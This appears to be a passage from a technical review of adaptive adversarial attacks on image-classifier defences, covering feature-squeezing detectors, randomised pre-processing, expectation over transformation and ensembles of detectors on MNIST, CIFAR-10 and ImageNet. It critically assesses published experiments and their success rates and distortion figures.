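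### Evading the joint detector

The detector that He and colleagues attacked differs from the published one. It computes predictions for the original image, a rounded copy and a smoothed copy, and takes the largest L1 distance between any two predictions, including those for the two squeezed copies. On MNIST, it used 1-bit rounding, a 2-by-2 median filter and a threshold of 0.3076, which Xu and colleagues had found the most accurate in their early experiments.

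The attack ran the classifier on the original image and the smoothed copy, and weighted their gradients equally. It left the rounded copy out of the gradient calculation because the gradient through rounding is zero. After each step, it computed the full score from all three predictions and kept the image only if the label was wrong and the score was below the threshold. Xu and colleagues, who received the code, describe the attack slightly differently, as a Carlini-Wagner L2 attack with an added penalty on the prediction distance.

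It succeeded on every image in both datasets:

| Dataset | Squeezers | Average L2 distortion | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit, median 2×2 | 4.76 | 0.209 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3-bit, median 2×2 | 0.601 | 0.168 |

The MNIST distortion of 4.76 is 23% higher than for 1-bit rounding alone and corresponds to turning about 23 of the 784 pixels from black to white. He and colleagues call it "still very small", which understates the change to a digit, but it equals the average distortion of the BIM examples in Xu and colleagues' own tests. CIFAR-10 had no recommended threshold for this configuration, so He and colleagues compared the attacked images with ordinary ones. The average score was 0.225 for the unaltered images and 0.168 for the attacked ones. A threshold on the score can't work here because the attacked images look more consistent than the legitimate ones.

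#### Why adding a squeezer seemed to help the attacker

On CIFAR-10, the attack on the joint detector needed a distortion of 0.601, less than the 0.945 needed by the attack on 3-bit rounding alone. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that adding a second squeezer made the system easier to evade.

That can hardly be right, because an image that evades the joint detector will usually defeat rounding alone. Suppose the classifier gives the wrong class 0.90 and the correct class 0.10 before squeezing, and the score for the rounded copy is 0.30. The score adds up the changes in all the probabilities, so the wrong class's lead of 0.80 can shrink by at most 0.30, and the rounded copy still gets the wrong label. The same holds for any accepted image on which the wrong class leads by more than the threshold. So if a distortion of 0.601 evades the joint detector, about the same distortion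 should defeat rounding alone.

So the attack on rounding alone must have missed closer examples, likely because its search ignored the squeezer. The joint attack at least had gradients from the smoothed copy, which would have driven it towards images that stay misclassified when a filter disturbs them. Such images are probably also more likely to stay misclassified after rounding.

Other figures from the same experiments also show how much measured distortion depends on the search. For the same 1-bit filter, the restart method found adversarial examples with a distortion of 3.86, and the Gumbel-Softmax method found them at 7.49. The average distortion for 6-bit rounding on MNIST was 1.33, lower than the 1.38 for no rounding, though it is implausible that rounding made the attack easier.

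Each of these distortions is an upper bound on what an attacker needs. He and colleagues compare them and conclude that the joint detector is at best marginally stronger than colour-depth reduction alone, but comparing two upper bounds can't show which system is stronger. The experiments do show that a distortion of 0.601 was enough to evade this joint detector on CIFAR-10, and a better attack could only lower that number.

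### The authors' reply

Xu and colleagues responded in their revised 2018 paper by running the Berkeley group's code against the new MNIST detector, with their own classifier and the same 100 images as in their tests of static attacks. They kept the attack's settings except for the target score, which they lowered from 0.3076 to 0.0029, the new detector's threshold. Besides the untargeted attack, they tried two targeted ones, one aimed at the next class in the numbering and the other at the least likely class.

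They also clipped the change to each pixel at various limits to see how many attacks would still succeed. They singled out a limit of 0.3, which many papers on MNIST treat as reasonable.

| Attack | Joint success rate, no limit | Joint success rate, clipped to 0.3 | Average L2 distortion, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 68% | 1% | 2.80 |
| Targeted, next class | 44% | 0% | 4.14 |
| Targeted, least likely class | 24% | 0% | 4.67 |

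The distortion column covers only the successful examples. Xu and colleagues attribute the fall from 100% to the different classifier and the much lower threshold. They add that without a limit on distortion, an attacker can always force a wrong label, often with images people would find unrecognisable or suspicious. They also propose randomising the filter as a further obstacle. They conclude that feature squeezing "is not immune to adversarial adaptation" but substantially changes the challenge an attacker faces.

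Part of this reply is sound. The threshold of 0.0029 is about a hundredth of the one He and colleagues had to beat, and it still rejected only 3.98% of legitimate images. For a confident two-class prediction, the wrong class needs a logit lead of about 1.7 after squeezing to pass the old threshold and about 6.5 to pass the new one. The attacker has to push the image further into the wrong class, so the original 100% success rate doesn't automatically apply to the new detector.

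The revised detector also drops the comparison between the two squeezed copies, but this can't explain the lower success rates. Removing a comparison can only lower the largest score, which makes an image easier to accept.

### Testing the reply

#### The success rates without a limit

With no limit on distortion, the attacker could replace a 7 with a genuine 3. The detector accepts about 96% of genuine digits, so it would be easy to find one that passes. The rates of 68%, 44% and 24% therefore reflect failures of the search, since an image that would pass always existed.

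Athalye and colleagues recommend checking that an attack reaches 100% success when the distortion is unlimited. If it doesn't, the attack is not performing optimally and needs improvement. They also advise adapting the next attack to the new version when a defender changes a defence after an evaluation. Xu and colleagues changed the target score but kept the other settings, which He and colleagues had chosen for a threshold a hundred times higher.

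A static attack did better against the same detector. When Sharma and Chen raised the confidence setting of the elastic-net attack, 97% of their images evaded the detector, although the attack made no use of the squeezers. An attacker who knows the detector can also use this static attack, so the adaptive attacker's true success rate must be at least as high.

#### Clipping to 0.3

The figures of 1%, 0% and 0% look much more favourable to the detector, but Xu and colleagues clipped the attack's changes to an L-infinity limit that its search did not enforce. The attack searched for images with a small L2 distortion.

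The largest change to a single pixel averaged 0.79 in the successful untargeted examples. Suppose the attack raises a black pixel to 0.79, which the 1-bit filter turns white. Clipping reduces the pixel to 0.3, and the filter turns it black again. This removes the change that fooled the classifier on the rounded copy, which helps explain why almost none of the clipped images succeeded.

An attack built for this limit would use the permitted changes differently. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L2 distortion of 8.4, three times the average for the successful untargeted examples. The limit therefore allows many images that a search for small L2 distortions would tend to miss. Within the limit, only a few pixels can cross the filter's cutoff, and they are mostly at the edges of strokes. A surrogate gradient would have helped the attack find the useful pixels, but the attack had no gradient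 for the 1-bit filter.

Even so, the MNIST detector may be hard to evade within this limit, because so few pixels can cross the cutoff. Experiments by Chen and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Under their surrogate-gradient attack at the same limit, an ordinary network with two-level rounding mislabelled about a quarter of the images. The MNIST threshold is so low that an image can pass only if its rounded copy gets nearly the same wrong prediction as the image. The joint success rate for that network and attack could therefore be no higher than about 25%, and the median filter would reduce it further. A stronger attack might do better. The success rate against the published detector could well be above 1%, but these experiments don't show that it is anywhere near 100%.

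#### Which limit is fair

Limiting adaptive attackers to 0.3 per pixel is also stricter than what Xu and colleagues had required of static ones. Their main MNIST tests included Carlini-Wagner L0 examples whose largest pixel change averaged 0.996, which they counted as adversarial examples the detector should catch. The successful untargeted adaptive examples had an L2 distance of 2.80 from their originals, which was smaller than that of the static BIM examples.

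Xu and colleagues argue that the adaptive examples looked suspicious to people, and they print samples. If they did, the same judgement should apply to static examples with equally large changes. Excluding those would remove some of the attacks that the median filter was included to detect.

#### The cost of the attack

Xu and colleagues also point out that the attack took about 20 seconds per MNIST image, some 60 times as long as the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, and that its random restarts made the outcome uncertain. Neither point matters much for security. Their own static L-infinity attack had taken about 50 seconds per image, and Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is not more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. The uncertainty also arose because rounding has no useful gradient, and an attacker can use a surrogate gradient instead.

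#### The colour datasets

The reply covers only MNIST. *The Odds are Odd* (2019), which proposes a rival detector, also notes this limit. Xu and colleagues explain that they left out CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because their detectors for those datasets use the non-local means filter, and they had no TensorFlow version of it.

This is the largest gap in the reply, because its main argument works against the detector on photographs. The published threshold on MNIST is about a hundred times stricter than the one He and colleagues beat, but on CIFAR-10 it is 1.1402, nearly four times looser than 0.3076. The attacked CIFAR-10 images of He and colleagues scored 0.168 on average, far below the published threshold. One of their squeezers, 3-bit rounding, also removes more detail than the published detector's 5-bit rounding. The only possible obstacle that nobody had yet tried to overcome was the non-local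 means filter.

### An attack on all three squeezers

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, attacked a detector with all three kinds of squeezer on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They were proposing a detector of their own and used feature squeezing as a baseline. Their attack minimises

cross-entropy(g(x′), t) + Σᵢ ‖g(x′) − g(sᵢ(x′))‖₁

The first term is small when the classifier gives the target class t a high probability. The second adds up the inconsistency scores for rounding, median smoothing and non-local means. Yu and colleagues used surrogate gradients for both rounding and non-local means, whereas He and colleagues had left rounding out of the gradient. Yu and colleagues also kept every pixel value within 0.1 of the original throughout the search, rather than putting a distance term in the loss, so the attack matched the perturbation limit.

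The researchers took 1,000 images from each dataset and used their own classifiers. The version of the attack they call PGD uses the loss above, while the Carlini-Wagner version replaces the cross-entropy term with a penalty on logits. The table gives the detection rates at two false positive rates.

| Dataset | Classifier | Attack | 10% false positives | 20% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
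| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | PGD | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | Inception-v3 | PGD | 6.2% | 6.8% |
| ImageNet | Inception-v3 | Carlini-Wagner | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | PGD | 0.8% | 7.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | Carlini-Wagner | 2.1% | 9.6% |

In every row of the table, the detector flagged a smaller share of attacked images than of legitimate ones. Against attackers who didn't know about the detector, its detection rates at 10% false positives had been 73.7% on ImageNet and 89.2% on CIFAR-10. The published detectors had a target of 5% false positives, which requires a higher threshold, and raising the threshold would flag no more of the attacked images in the table.

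The non-local means filter therefore did little to stop an attacker who had a gradient for it. Of these tests, this one is the closest to the published colour detectors, although it used different classifiers and thresholds. It also answers the question that Xu and colleagues had left open because they lacked the software.

Part of the effect came from the high distortion limit. A change of 0.1 is about 26 steps on the 256-level scale, and Yu and colleagues say it often produces visible distortion. They also ran static attacks on ImageNet at the same limit, which separates the effect of attack strength from that of adaptation. At 10% false positives, the detector caught 67.2% of the static PGD examples but only 0.2% of the adaptive ones, so PGD's success depended mostly on adaptation. The detector caught only 2.0% of the static Carlini-Wagner examples, so adaptation could add little to that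 attack.

At a limit of 0.03, the detector caught 75.8% of the static PGD examples and 33.6% of the static Carlini-Wagner examples. Yu and colleagues give no adaptive results for feature squeezing at this smaller limit. For CIFAR-10, the earlier experiments suggest that much smaller changes would be enough. He and colleagues evaded two squeezers with an average L2 distortion of 0.601, which is about 0.011 per pixel value if spread evenly, though some values will have changed by more.

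A low detection rate also doesn't prove that the attack fooled the classifier. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, an attack that put too much weight on consistency produced images with stable predictions, but the classifier still labelled most of them correctly. Yu and colleagues chose the weights in the attack on their own detector so that nearly every image got a wrong label, but they don't report how often their attack on feature squeezing both fooled the classifier and evaded detection. The attack on feature squeezing probably left few images with the correct label, since it could change every pixel by 0.1 and the static version was already strong.

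Some later summaries omit these attacks. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) says feature squeezing detects adversarial examples with high accuracy and minimal false positives, much as the original paper's abstract does. That is true of most of the static attacks in the original tests. But on colour photographs, an attacker who optimises against the squeezers can get images past the detector more often than an honest user can.

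## Random squeezing

In all these adaptive attacks, the attacker could run the same squeezers as the detector. Xu and colleagues propose to prevent this by having the detector draw a squeezer's settings for each image from a cryptographic random generator, so that the attacker can't check in advance whether an image will pass. The detector could move the 1-bit filter's cutoff by up to 0.1 in either direction, perhaps separately for each pixel, or it could smooth randomly chosen regions.

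### A random cutoff on MNIST

Xu and colleagues tested the idea by drawing the 1-bit filter's cutoff from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625. They first used the adaptive attack designed for the fixed cutoff, then a version designed for cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together. The table gives joint success rates with no limit on distortion, averaged over ten runs for the random cutoff.

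| Attack | Fixed cutoff | Random cutoff | Random cutoff, attack on three cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 68% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| Targeted, next class | 44% | 16.2% | 34.5% |
| Targeted, least likely class | 24% | 7.6% | 28.5% |

An attacker who minimises distortion has no reason to push a pixel far past the cutoff, which helps explain the drop in the third column. A black pixel raised to 0.51 always turns white at a fixed cutoff of 0.5, but turns white in only 56% of random draws of the cutoff. A pixel raised to 0.65 turns white in 99% of draws. An attacker who expects a random cutoff can therefore push the important pixels further.

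The attack on three cutoffs recovered much of the lost success, since about 89% of the random cutoffs lie between 0.4 and 0.6. It also increased the average L2 distortion, from 2.80 to 3.63 for the untargeted attack and from 4.67 to 5.76 for the attack targeting the least likely class. Xu and colleagues say many of the resulting images look unrecognisable or suspicious.

For the least likely class, the attack on three cutoffs did better against the random detector (28.5%) than the original attack did against the fixed one (24%). The gap is only four or five images and may be chance, but it fits the earlier signs that the original search missed images that would have evaded the fixed detector.

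### Expectation over transformation

The general method for attacking random defences is expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed it to make objects that fool a classifier from many angles. They 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Instead of optimising one version of an image, the attacker optimises the average over random transformations t from a distribution T:

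maximise E[log P(y* | t(x′))], subject to E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε

Here y* is the target class, d is a distance and E is the average over T. At each step, the attacker draws some transformations, computes the gradient through each one and averages the results.

Against a random joint detector, the attacker can average the inconsistency scores in the same way and minimise

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′) + k · (1/m) Σⱼ Σᵢ ‖g(x′) − g(sᵢⱼ(x′))‖₁

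where sᵢⱼ is squeezer i with the settings from draw j, and m is the number of draws. The first two terms need no averaging because the detector takes its label from the unsqueezed image.

Suppose the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.95 before squeezing. After squeezing, it gives that class 0.95 if one particular pixel has turned white and 0.05 if the pixel has turned black. With two classes, the inconsistency score is then either 0 or 1.8. The scores for three equally likely cutoffs are:

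| Pixel value | Cutoff 0.4 | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.6 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attack on the fixed cutoff of 0.5 can stop raising the pixel at 0.51, where the score is already 0. With random cutoffs, the average score at 0.51 is still 0.6, so an EOT attack keeps raising the pixel until its value passes 0.6. The EOT attack also needs a surrogate gradient for the rounding step.

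A low average score limits how often the detector can reject the image, but doesn't guarantee that the image passes on every draw. Scores are never negative, so the share of draws above the threshold is at most the average score divided by the threshold. With the MNIST threshold of 0.0029, an average of 0.00029 means the detector rejects the image in at most 10% of draws.

*Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that averaging a random classifier's outputs over all draws gives a deterministic classifier. The attacker therefore has a fixed target again, but has to estimate it, typically from 10 to 30 draws. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image, as in the MNIST test.

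### Adding noise before squeezing

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, combined feature squeezing with random noise. Their method adds a random number between −δ and δ to every pixel value, clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, squeezes the image and classifies it. The method is meant to correct the prediction and doesn't compare predictions or reject inputs.

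They used the same classifiers and static attacks as the original experiments, and set δ to 0.2 for the MNIST filter below, 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Squeezer | Attacked images, no noise | Attacked images, noise | Legitimate images, no noise | Legitimate images, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit | 62.70 | 60.98 | 99.33 | 99.31 |
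| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit | 20.55 | 49.19 | 94.55 | 85.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Median 2×2 | 77.27 | 78.36 | 89.29 | 86.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-local 11-3-4 | 53.00 | 60.58 | 91.18 | 90.90 |
| ImageNet | None | 2.78 | 67.82 | 69.70 | 64.00 |
| ImageNet | 5-bit | 30.56 | 67.97 | 69.40 | 63.00 |
| ImageNet | Median 2×2 | 68.11 | 66.46 | 65.40 | 57.00 |

Adding noise greatly improved 5-bit rounding, but on ImageNet noise alone did just as well as the two combined, so nearly all the benefit there apparently came from the noise. Noise added little or nothing to the median filter, which already undid most of these attacks.

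Sharad and colleagues then attacked the combination of noise and rounding with EOT and surrogate gradients, using 100 ImageNet images and random target classes. The attack succeeded, but the noise slowed it. Without noise, the target class reached a probability of 0.8 in fewer than 20 steps, whereas with noise it took about 45 steps to reach 0.6 at δ = 0.1 and about 140 at δ = 0.2. High-confidence examples also required more distortion, with a normalised L2 distance above 0.035 at δ = 0.2, compared with less than 0.02 without noise. Sharad and colleagues suggest that this may be enough protection where attackers have little time or can make only small changes. Needing 140 steps would make little difference to an attacker who can prepare images in advance.

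### A barrage of transformations

A defender can also choose at random among many kinds of transformation. Edward Raff and colleagues used this approach in Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a 2019 method that is also for correcting predictions. For each image, BaRT randomly selects the transformations, their order and their settings. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists JPEG compression, swirling, noise, zooming and colour changes among BaRT's ten groups of transformations. Raff and colleagues reported that BaRT was 24 times as accurate under attack as earlier defences.

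Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, traced part of this result to a weak attack. Raff and colleagues had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and used its gradients in place of the transformation's. Each of the network's output pixels depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the network couldn't imitate a crop, which moves pixels much further.

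Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and allowed changes of up to 16/255. Its accuracy was 88.10% without an attack and 52.32% under an attack with the imitation networks. An attack that treated every transformation as if it returned the image unchanged lowered accuracy to 36.49%, and one that used exact gradients where they existed lowered it to 25.24%.

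They then built a stronger defence, using only transformations with exact gradients and tuning the settings automatically. Their improved attack reduced its accuracy on Imagenette from 89.04% to 6.34%. Ordinary EOT reduced it only to 70.79%, which made the defence look robust. An adversarially trained network without randomness kept 37.10% accuracy.

The improved attack still averaged over random draws, but averaged the logits before computing the loss, which made the gradient estimates less noisy. It also changed how gradients passed through the network and used an optimiser that combines gradients from many earlier steps. Without those earlier gradients, the attack reduced accuracy only to 51%. A defence may therefore withstand ordinary EOT only because it makes the optimisation noisy.

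On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, randomness helped, but the tuned defence kept only 29.91% accuracy under the improved attack, compared with 45.30% for adversarial training.

### Attacks without averaging

Many random defences can be broken without EOT. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated published attacks on five of them with one random draw per step. Success rates were 100% with EOT and between 96.1% and 100% without it. Against one defence, the attack succeeded on 99.0% of images with 1,000 gradient computations, where the original attack had used 30,000. Most of these results concern defences that try to correct the model's prediction, but one of the five, by Roth and colleagues, is a detector.

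The attacks worked because an iterative attack with small steps already averages over the draws. Each step uses a different draw, so changes that help on only a few draws tend to cancel out and those that help on most draws accumulate. Gao and colleagues found EOT useful only against defences with much more randomness.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) breaks a consistency detector for speech recognition and similarly concludes that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason to include it.

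### Attackers who can only submit inputs

Randomness is more useful against an attacker who can see only the model's outputs. Such an attacker changes an image slightly and checks whether the output has moved in the right direction, and random processing can make this hard to tell. In conference slides on the 2022 paper, Gao calls random pre-processing "not promising" overall but agrees that it makes these attacks harder. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes the same effect and warns that random pre-processing can also reduce accuracy on legitimate inputs.

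An attacker may still guess the kind of processing. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that attackers can approximate common pre-processing steps because there are few of them. It proposes scrambling files with a secret encryption key before classification. A squeezer can't scramble an image this way, because the unmodified classifier has to recognise the result.

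Random defences also have a weakness that fixed ones lack, because an attacker can resubmit the same image and get a new draw. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a random classifier labels an image correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N. By the same arithmetic, an adversarial image with a 10% chance of passing a detector has an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. However, the operator would see many rejections from the same client and could block it.

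Lucas and colleagues also tested whether three defences that correct predictions were robust because of their randomness. They attacked each defence with PGD, both with its usual random noise and with a fixed seed that made the noise the same every time. Fixing the seed left two defences about as robust as before. The accuracy of the third, DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with a generative model, fell from 88% to 67%, but alternating among three noise patterns restored it to 88%. Most of the protection therefore came from combining several noisy copies or removing noise, and little from unpredictability.

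### What randomness costs the defender

If a classifier gives the same prediction whatever the random draw, the randomness offers no protection. If its predictions vary, some legitimate inputs get wrong labels. Gao and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with inputs that are single numbers. The two classes follow normal distributions centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier looks only at the sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1. If that number also has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move an input by 0.5, their formulas give:

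| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Correct labels that survive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Adjusted, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues define robustness by the last column, where the random shift helps. But accuracy under attack falls from 69.1% to 60.9%, because the defence causes more errors than it prevents. Adjusting the classifier and taking a majority vote restore the classifier's accuracy but remove the gain in robustness.

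This theorem concerns corrected predictions. If randomness changes the predictions on more legitimate images, a detector needs a higher threshold. In Sharad and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, noise and 5-bit rounding lowered accuracy on legitimate images from 94.84% to 85.03%. That drop of 9.81 percentage points is about twice the 5% of legitimate images that the detector may reject.

The 3-bit filter does similar damage without noise. Xu and colleagues had to set its threshold at 1.7822, compared with 0.3301 for the 5-bit filter, and it detected 40.9% of static attacks. Noise that makes the squeezed prediction harder to anticipate can therefore also let a much larger inconsistency go undetected.

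Randomness does much less harm on MNIST. Adding noise of up to 0.2 before the 1-bit filter has the same effect as drawing each pixel's cutoff from between 0.3 and 0.7, a wider range than the detector's random cutoff usually covered. Accuracy on legitimate digits barely changed because few pixels fall in that range, so the detection threshold could probably stay low. An attacker can also get around the randomness easily, since a pixel above 0.7 turns white on every draw.

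On colour images, non-local means loses only 0.28 percentage points of accuracy on legitimate CIFAR-10 images when noise is added, because it averages most of the noise away. This averaging also leaves less unpredictability for an attacker to overcome.

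## Whether several weak detectors make a strong one

A defender who can't find one good detector may try to combine several weak ones. Feature squeezing does this when it takes the largest score from two or three squeezers, and He and colleagues attacked it as one example of this approach. They also tested an ensemble of specialised classifiers and a set of three unrelated detectors.

### The argument from independent misses

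Suppose three detectors each miss 20% of adversarial examples, and a system rejects an image if any of them flags it. If the misses are independent, the probability that all three miss the same example is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Two more detectors like these would lower this to 0.03%.

False alarms also accumulate. Three detectors that each reject 5% of legitimate images would together reject 14.3% if their false alarms were independent. To keep the total at 5%, each could reject only 1.7%, which requires higher thresholds and causes more misses. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, cutting the false positive rate from 4.93% to 1.28% raised the share of missed examples from about 15% to 38%. If misses were independent, three detectors that each missed 38% would together miss 5.5%, so combining detectors still looks attractive even with the higher thresholds.

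The original experiments allow a rough check of whether the squeezers miss adversarial examples independently. On CIFAR-10, 5-bit rounding alone missed 69.1% of successful adversarial examples, non-local means missed 44.9% and the 2-by-2 median filter missed 16.4%. If these misses were independent, all three squeezers would miss the same example 5.1% of the time, but the joint detector missed 15.5%. Part of the gap comes from the joint detector's higher threshold, and its non-local means filter had slightly different settings. The squeezers also tended to miss the same examples, especially those from FGSM. All of these examples came from static attackers, who weren't trying to fool the squeezers together.

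### What an adaptive attacker looks for

The calculation treats an adversarial example as a random draw, but an adaptive attacker searches the images near the original and needs only one that the classifier mislabels and every detector accepts.

An adversarial image that gets past every detector can exist even if the detectors' misses are independent. Changing each pixel of an MNIST digit by at most one intensity level gives up to 3^784 versions. Suppose the classifier mislabels only one version in a billion, and three detectors each independently accept 20% of those. Up to about 10^363 mislabelled versions would still get past all three. Real detectors give similar scores to similar images, so they might reject every mislabelled version of a particular digit, but a low average miss rate doesn't establish that they do.

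The extra distortion needed to pass several detectors depends on the directions in which the attacker has to change the image. Suppose three detectors reject a wrongly labelled image, and each would accept it after a further change of 0.1 in some direction, measured by L2. If the three directions are the same, a change of 0.1 passes all three detectors. If they are at right angles, the attacker needs a change of √(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.17. If two of them are opposite, any change that brings the image closer to passing one detector takes it further from passing the other, and no nearby image passes both.

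In a space with thousands of pixel values, two directions chosen at random are almost at right angles. Detectors that merely differ should therefore force an attacker to distort the image somewhat more, but ruling out evasion requires detectors that conflict, so that changes that evade one trigger another. This reasoning assumes that the detectors' boundaries are flat near the image, which is only roughly true, so it needs to be tested experimentally.

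### An ensemble of specialists

Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné proposed a defence in 2017 called specialists+1, based on the observation that attacks often push a given class towards the same few wrong classes. For each class, they ran untargeted FGSM attacks and collected the classes that accounted for the top 80% of the resulting errors. They trained one specialist network on this set of classes and another on all the remaining classes. With ten digits, this gives 20 specialists, and a generalist trained on every class brings the total to 21 networks.

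The ensemble labels an image as follows:

1. The generalist picks a class.
2. If every specialist trained on that class picks it too, the ensemble outputs it.
3. Otherwise, the ensemble outputs the class with the most votes among all 21 networks.

The ensemble's confidence is the share of voting networks that chose the winning class, and a system can reject images with low confidence. Abbasi and Gagné found that static attacks produced low confidence. They reasoned that an attacker could not fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists at once.

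Each class belongs to exactly one set in each of the ten pairs, so ten specialists can output any given digit. For a unanimous vote, an attacker has to fool those ten and the generalist, 11 networks in all. The other ten specialists can't output the target class, and the voting rule ignores them when the 11 agree.

He and colleagues added up the penalties for these 11 networks and minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ J(Fⱼ(x′), y*)

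where y* is a randomly chosen target class, Fⱼ is one of the networks that know this class, and J is the penalty for not yet choosing it. The attack succeeded on every MNIST image they tried. All 11 networks chose the target class each time, so the ensemble reported the highest possible confidence and no confidence threshold could have rejected the images.

The mean L2 distortion was 2.50, which He and colleagues report as 81.2% higher than for a single classifier. This comparison probably overstates the ensemble's benefit. It implies a baseline of 1.38, which matches their average for untargeted attacks on an undefended MNIST classifier, but the attacks on the ensemble were targeted, which are harder. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, targeted attacks on an undefended MNIST network had a mean distortion of 2.05. The mean for the ensemble was only 22% higher than that, although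 the networks differed.

The specialists also did worst against attacks whose target was a class with which attacks often confuse the original digit, although they should have done best there. The randomly chosen target was such a class in 33 of the attacks, and these needed a mean distortion of only 1.86. He and colleagues did not test the defence on CIFAR-10, because the networks that Abbasi and Gagné describe for it are inaccurate and often disagree even about unaltered images.

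### Three unrelated detectors

Abbasi and Gagné had designed their networks to work together. To test a combination without such a design, He and colleagues joined three published detectors on CIFAR-10:

- Gong and colleagues train a separate network to tell original images from adversarial ones.
- Metzen and colleagues do the same, but their detector reads the classifier's inner layers instead of the image.
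- Feinman and colleagues estimate how densely legitimate images fill the region around an input in the classifier's last hidden layer, and reject inputs from sparse regions.

Each of the three detectors outputs a number Dⱼ, which is positive when the detector classifies the image as more likely adversarial than not. The combined system rejects an image if any detector does, which happens when the largest of the three numbers, D, is positive.

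An attack on this system has to fool the classifier and keep D below zero. He and colleagues merged the two tasks with a construction from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, which treats "adversarial" as an additional class. If the classifier F has N classes, the merged classifier G has N + 1:

G(x)ᵢ = F(x)ᵢ for the ordinary classes, i ≤ N

G(x)ᵢ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ F(x)ⱼ for the additional class, i = N + 1

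Suppose the classifier's largest logit is 8, for the wrong class the attacker wants, and the three detectors output −1.2, −0.4 and 0.3. Then D is 0.3 and the additional class gets a logit of 1.3 × 8 = 10.4. This exceeds 8, so G labels the image "adversarial". If the attacker lowers the third detector's output to −0.5, D becomes −0.4, the additional class gets 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, and G outputs the wrong class. As long as the largest logit is positive, any image that G places in an ordinary class gets the same label from F and passes all three detectors.

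The attacker can now run the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on G as if no detector existed. Because D is a maximum, each step targets whichever detector currently gives the highest score. Carlini and Wagner multiplied by the largest logit so that the additional class would have values on the same scale as the others. If the detectors' part of the objective varied by several orders of magnitude, no single value of the constant c would balance it against the distortion.

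The mean L2 distortion rose from 0.11 for the unprotected network to 0.18 for the network with all three detectors, an increase of about 60%. If a distortion of 0.18 were spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value would change by less than one step on the 256-level scale. An attacker who has to submit an ordinary 8-bit file would need somewhat larger changes, since rounding would erase many changes this small.

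He and colleagues say that fooling the combination takes little more distortion than fooling the strongest detector alone, but they don't report the distortion for each detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* reports that the Gong detector alone raised the required distortion on CIFAR-10 by less than 5%. Most of the 60% increase must therefore come from the other two detectors or from the need to fool all three at once.

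The Gong detector was also weak against static attacks on these images, and had to reject 40% of legitimate images to catch 70% of the attacks. A combination that rejects every input any member rejects has a false positive rate at least as high as each member's at the same setting. This experiment is therefore better evidence about combining poor detectors than about combining detectors an operator would consider using.

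### How much transfer explains

He and colleagues attributed the small gain from combining three detectors to transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. They made adversarial examples for each detector alone and tested them on the other two. The table gives the share that each detector missed.

| Made to evade | Gong fooled | Metzen fooled | Feinman fooled |
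|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Transfer between different detectors ranges from 18% to 96%, so it can explain only part of the result. An attacker who relies on transfer alone does best with examples made for the Metzen detector. The Gong detector missed 51% of these and the Feinman detector missed 92%, so between 43% and 51% fooled all three. At most 18% of the examples made for the Feinman detector fooled all three. The attacker needed joint optimisation to get the remaining images past the ensemble.

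The high figures in the last column may reflect the Feinman detector's weakness against Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 rather than transfer. If it misses most of these examples whatever they were made to fool, it will also miss most of those made to fool another detector. To separate the two explanations, He and colleagues would have needed a fourth row with examples made to fool only the classifier.

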